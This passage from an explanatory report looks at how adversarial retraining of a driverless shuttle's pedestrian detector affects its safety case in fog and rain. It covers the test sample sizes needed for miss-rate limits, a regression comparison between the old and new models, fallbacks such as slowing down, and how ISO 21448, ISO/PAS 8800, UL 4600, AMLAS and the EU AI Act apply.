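| Fog after dark, visibility 200–1,000 m | 1% | 0.2 points | All the recordings come from well-lit streets |
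| Light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour | 1% | 0.2 points | The test team wiped the lens between runs |

The company can address the counter-arguments by putting a visibility meter on the shuttle, recording on an unlit street or leaving the lens wet. If it can't answer one of them, it should narrow the sub-claim, for example to fog on lit streets. A sub-claim about resistance to attack may belong in the safety case too, since Hawkins and colleagues include security requirements that affect safety. That sub-claim would also need results from each kind of weather.

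The 1% limit looks much weaker than the original limit of one in 10,000. The company might justify it by adding a radar that finds at least 99% of the pedestrians the camera model misses, so that the two together miss fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. Hawkins and colleagues accept that redundancy can reduce the burden on a machine-learning component.

But the radar's 99% has to apply to the people this camera model misses. Retraining may change which people are missed, so a figure measured with the old model can't be relied on either. Measuring it directly is also slow, because a camera model that misses 1% of pedestrians produces only one useful case per 100 encounters. Splitting the limit between two sensors reduces the testing only if the company has a separate argument, such as one based on how radar travels through fog, that the two rarely fail on the same person.

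### How many test cases a limit needs

Suppose the true miss rate is p and the company tests n independent pedestrian encounters. The chance of seeing no misses at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a model at the limit would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 encounters with no misses. To support the same claim, it needs 473 encounters if it sees one miss and 628 if it sees two. It should choose the number of encounters before testing starts, because adding cases until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

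A tighter limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 encounters without a miss, and the original limit of one in 10,000 requires 29,956. A single shuttle is unlikely to meet that many pedestrians in fog, so test drives alone probably never supported the original claim at this level of confidence.

A test with 299 cases is also hard to pass. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of finishing without a miss. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A good model may therefore fail because the sample was too small, so a company that expects a few misses should plan for more cases from the start.

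Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A 30-frame-a-second camera takes 299 pictures in about ten seconds, but if they all show the same pedestrian, they count as one encounter. Even 299 different people filmed on the same two foggy mornings share the same light and kind of fog. The test should spread its cases over many days and places, and include enough near the 200-metre limit, where the model is most likely to fail.

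Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If the engineers train five models whose true miss rate is exactly 1%, and test each on 299 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. Reusing the same cases is worse, since the engineers can adjust the next model to fit those cases, so Hawkins and colleagues require the final verification data to stay hidden from the developers. Recordings that the developers used to choose the adversarial training budget no longer count as verification data, even if no model trained on them.

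### Comparing the new model with the old one

The regression test runs both models on the same encounters. Suppose there are 2,000 of them in daylight fog, with these results:

| | New model finds the pedestrian | New model misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds the pedestrian | 1,986 | 10 |
| Old model misses the pedestrian | 2 | 2 |

The new model missed 12 people, or 0.6%. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is just below 1%, so the model meets the acceptance limit. But the old model missed only four, and the rise of 0.4 percentage points is twice what the table of sub-claims allows.

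Only the 12 encounters on which the models' results differ show which model is better. If neither were better, each difference would be equally likely to favor either model, and the chance of ten or more favoring the old one would be about 2%. Retraining very probably made the detector worse, although it still meets the limit.

The company should look more closely at the ten new misses than at the percentage. If they have nothing in common, the company might decide that the extra protection against attack is worth a small loss in detection. If all ten are children, or people in dark clothes, the model could break the acceptance limit on a route past a school or in winter. A comparison of the two models should also include the acceptance limit, because a new model can match the old one and still fail a stricter limit.

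A small regression test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the miss rate hasn't risen. With 299 encounters and an old miss rate of 0.3%, doubling the rate would raise the expected number of misses only from about one to about two. The sub-claims therefore state the largest rise the company will accept, and the test must be big enough to rule out a larger one.

Hawkins and colleagues also mention shadow deployment, in which a new system runs in the real environment while a stable one stays in use. This would expose the shuttle's new model to fresh foggy encounters without letting it control the brakes. But the old model would still decide when to slow down, so shadow deployment has the same problem as replayed recordings.

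### If the model fails in fog

The company could retrain the model, perhaps with a smaller perturbation budget or more varied pictures. Retraining changes the weights, so the company would have to retest every condition and resistance to attack, since a change that improves performance in fog could weaken it on rainy nights. Once the engineers use the fog recordings the model failed on to find out what went wrong, those recordings become development data, and the company needs new ones for verification.

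Another option is to narrow the operational design domain, for example by raising the minimum visibility from 200 metres to 500. The company can then drop the sub-claim for thicker fog, but it needs evidence that the shuttle or its dispatcher will know when visibility falls below 500 metres, including in the middle of a trip. Because fog can thicken quickly, the company also has to show that the shuttle can stop somewhere safe, and that the detector works well enough during the minute or two this takes.

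A less drastic option is to run the shuttle more slowly in fog. With a one-second reaction time and gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 46 metres to stop. At 25 km/h it needs about 15. In fog with 200 metres' visibility, a pedestrian keeps about 50% of their contrast at 46 metres and 80% at 15. The slower shuttle can therefore detect the pedestrian later, when they are much clearer, and still stop in time. This supports trying lower speeds, but the company would still have to measure the miss rate at the shorter distances.

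To slow down in fog, the vehicle also needs a fog monitor, which has its own miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor fails in fewer than 1% of fog episodes, the company needs 299 independent episodes without a failure. A district with 30 foggy mornings a year would take ten years to supply them, so the company would need to collect data in several places, use a fog chamber, or buy a visibility sensor whose error rate the manufacturer has established.

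The monitor should not rely on the detector's confidence, because a model that has learned to ignore faint edges might report high confidence that a foggy street is empty. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that monitors the light level and hands control back to a human driver when it gets too dark. A driverless shuttle would need a different fallback, because nobody is on board to take over.

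### What the safety standards require

The retraining falls between two kinds of safety work. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a detector that misses people in fog. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, written while the standard was a draft, describes the standard's process. Developers specify what the system should do, analyse the risks and look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. They test the known dangerous scenarios and then search for unknown ones. If too much risk remains, they modify the system and go back to the requirements.

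That process excludes deliberate attacks, so the standard doesn't cover the reason for retraining the shuttle, but it does cover the effect of retraining in fog. If a company's security team treats the new weights as a security patch, the company could easily release them without repeating the process.

ISO/PAS 8800, whose December 2024 edition is still current, extends ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. According to its introduction, the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. It includes clauses on re-evaluating that argument periodically during operation, and on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a model. A company might be tempted to skip revalidation if the model scores well in clear weather.

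In the United States, UL 4600 lists the topics a safety case for an autonomous product must address. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current text, which added driverless trucks. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, reproduces the scope section, which does not assume a structured operating environment. A company whose vehicle needs one to operate safely has to say so in its safety case. The scope also includes the effects of biased or incomplete test data, which covers several of the counter-arguments about the shuttle's fog recordings.

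UL 4600 leaves most of information security to other standards. According to GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, it requires a security plan and covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but does not cover security in detail. A company could therefore satisfy it without examining how an adversarial defence affects its detector in fog, unless its own team adds that question. Teams are expected to make such additions, since the standard describes its lists of prompts as incomplete.

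AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, has the clearest rule for a changed model. A company must repeat the whole deployment stage for every later update, including tests of the model inside the vehicle against a defined set of operational scenarios. Those scenarios would have to include fog. But AMLAS is guidance from a university programme, so it binds only companies that have chosen or agreed to follow it.

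No single document covers everything the shuttle needs. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, are insufficient for highly automated vehicles. It presents UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements to them that help assure safety within a stated operating domain.

### Published safety cases

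Few safety cases are available for a company to copy, and even fewer deal with adversarial training. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a complete public safety case for its detector, is the closest in subject. Its developers leave out security on the grounds that ISO 21448 excludes attacks. They classify SMIRK's safety measures as careful design and run-time detection of unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial training would fit most naturally in a third category from their review, enhanced robustness.

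SMIRK also runs in a simulator, with a deliberately minimal operating domain. It is a good model for laying out an argument and its evidence, but it provides no data on how a retrained detector behaves in real fog.

The UL 4600 committee may publish an example safety case. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a meeting notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), records that the committee planned to discuss an annex containing one in April 2026. An example that traced one claim through a model's retraining would be especially useful, because most published guidance covers models only up to their first release.

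### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* text requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Slowing a shuttle down in fog would be one such plan. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attacks, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. A developer has to satisfy both paragraphs, so a gain under paragraph 5 can't make up for a loss under paragraph 4.

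Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Adversarial training could make those figures out of date even if nothing else about the product has changed. The system has to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, although Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "consistent" or "lifecycle".

These duties do not yet apply because an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products under the safety laws in Section A of the Act's first annex, the date is 2 August 2028.

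Vehicle approval laws are in Section B, so only a handful of the amended Act's articles apply directly to vehicles, and Article 15 isn't one of them. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 109* text requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The shuttle company's immediate duties therefore come from vehicle law, such as the 2022 regulation on automated driving systems.

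The amendment also treats the two kinds of robustness separately. It will count a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the system meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. This provision does not cover robustness or accuracy, so a company that uses it still needs evidence about errors in the operating environment.

Retraining a system that the Act does cover directly could require a new official assessment. *Article 43* of the Act requires one after any "substantial modification". *Recital 128* applies this to any change that may affect compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture.

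Adversarial training doesn't change the architecture, but it can double the error rate in fog, so it probably qualifies if the system is intended for use in fog. A provider could argue otherwise, because recitals explain the law and don't bind in the way articles do. The provider's best evidence would be a regression test for each condition, run before release.
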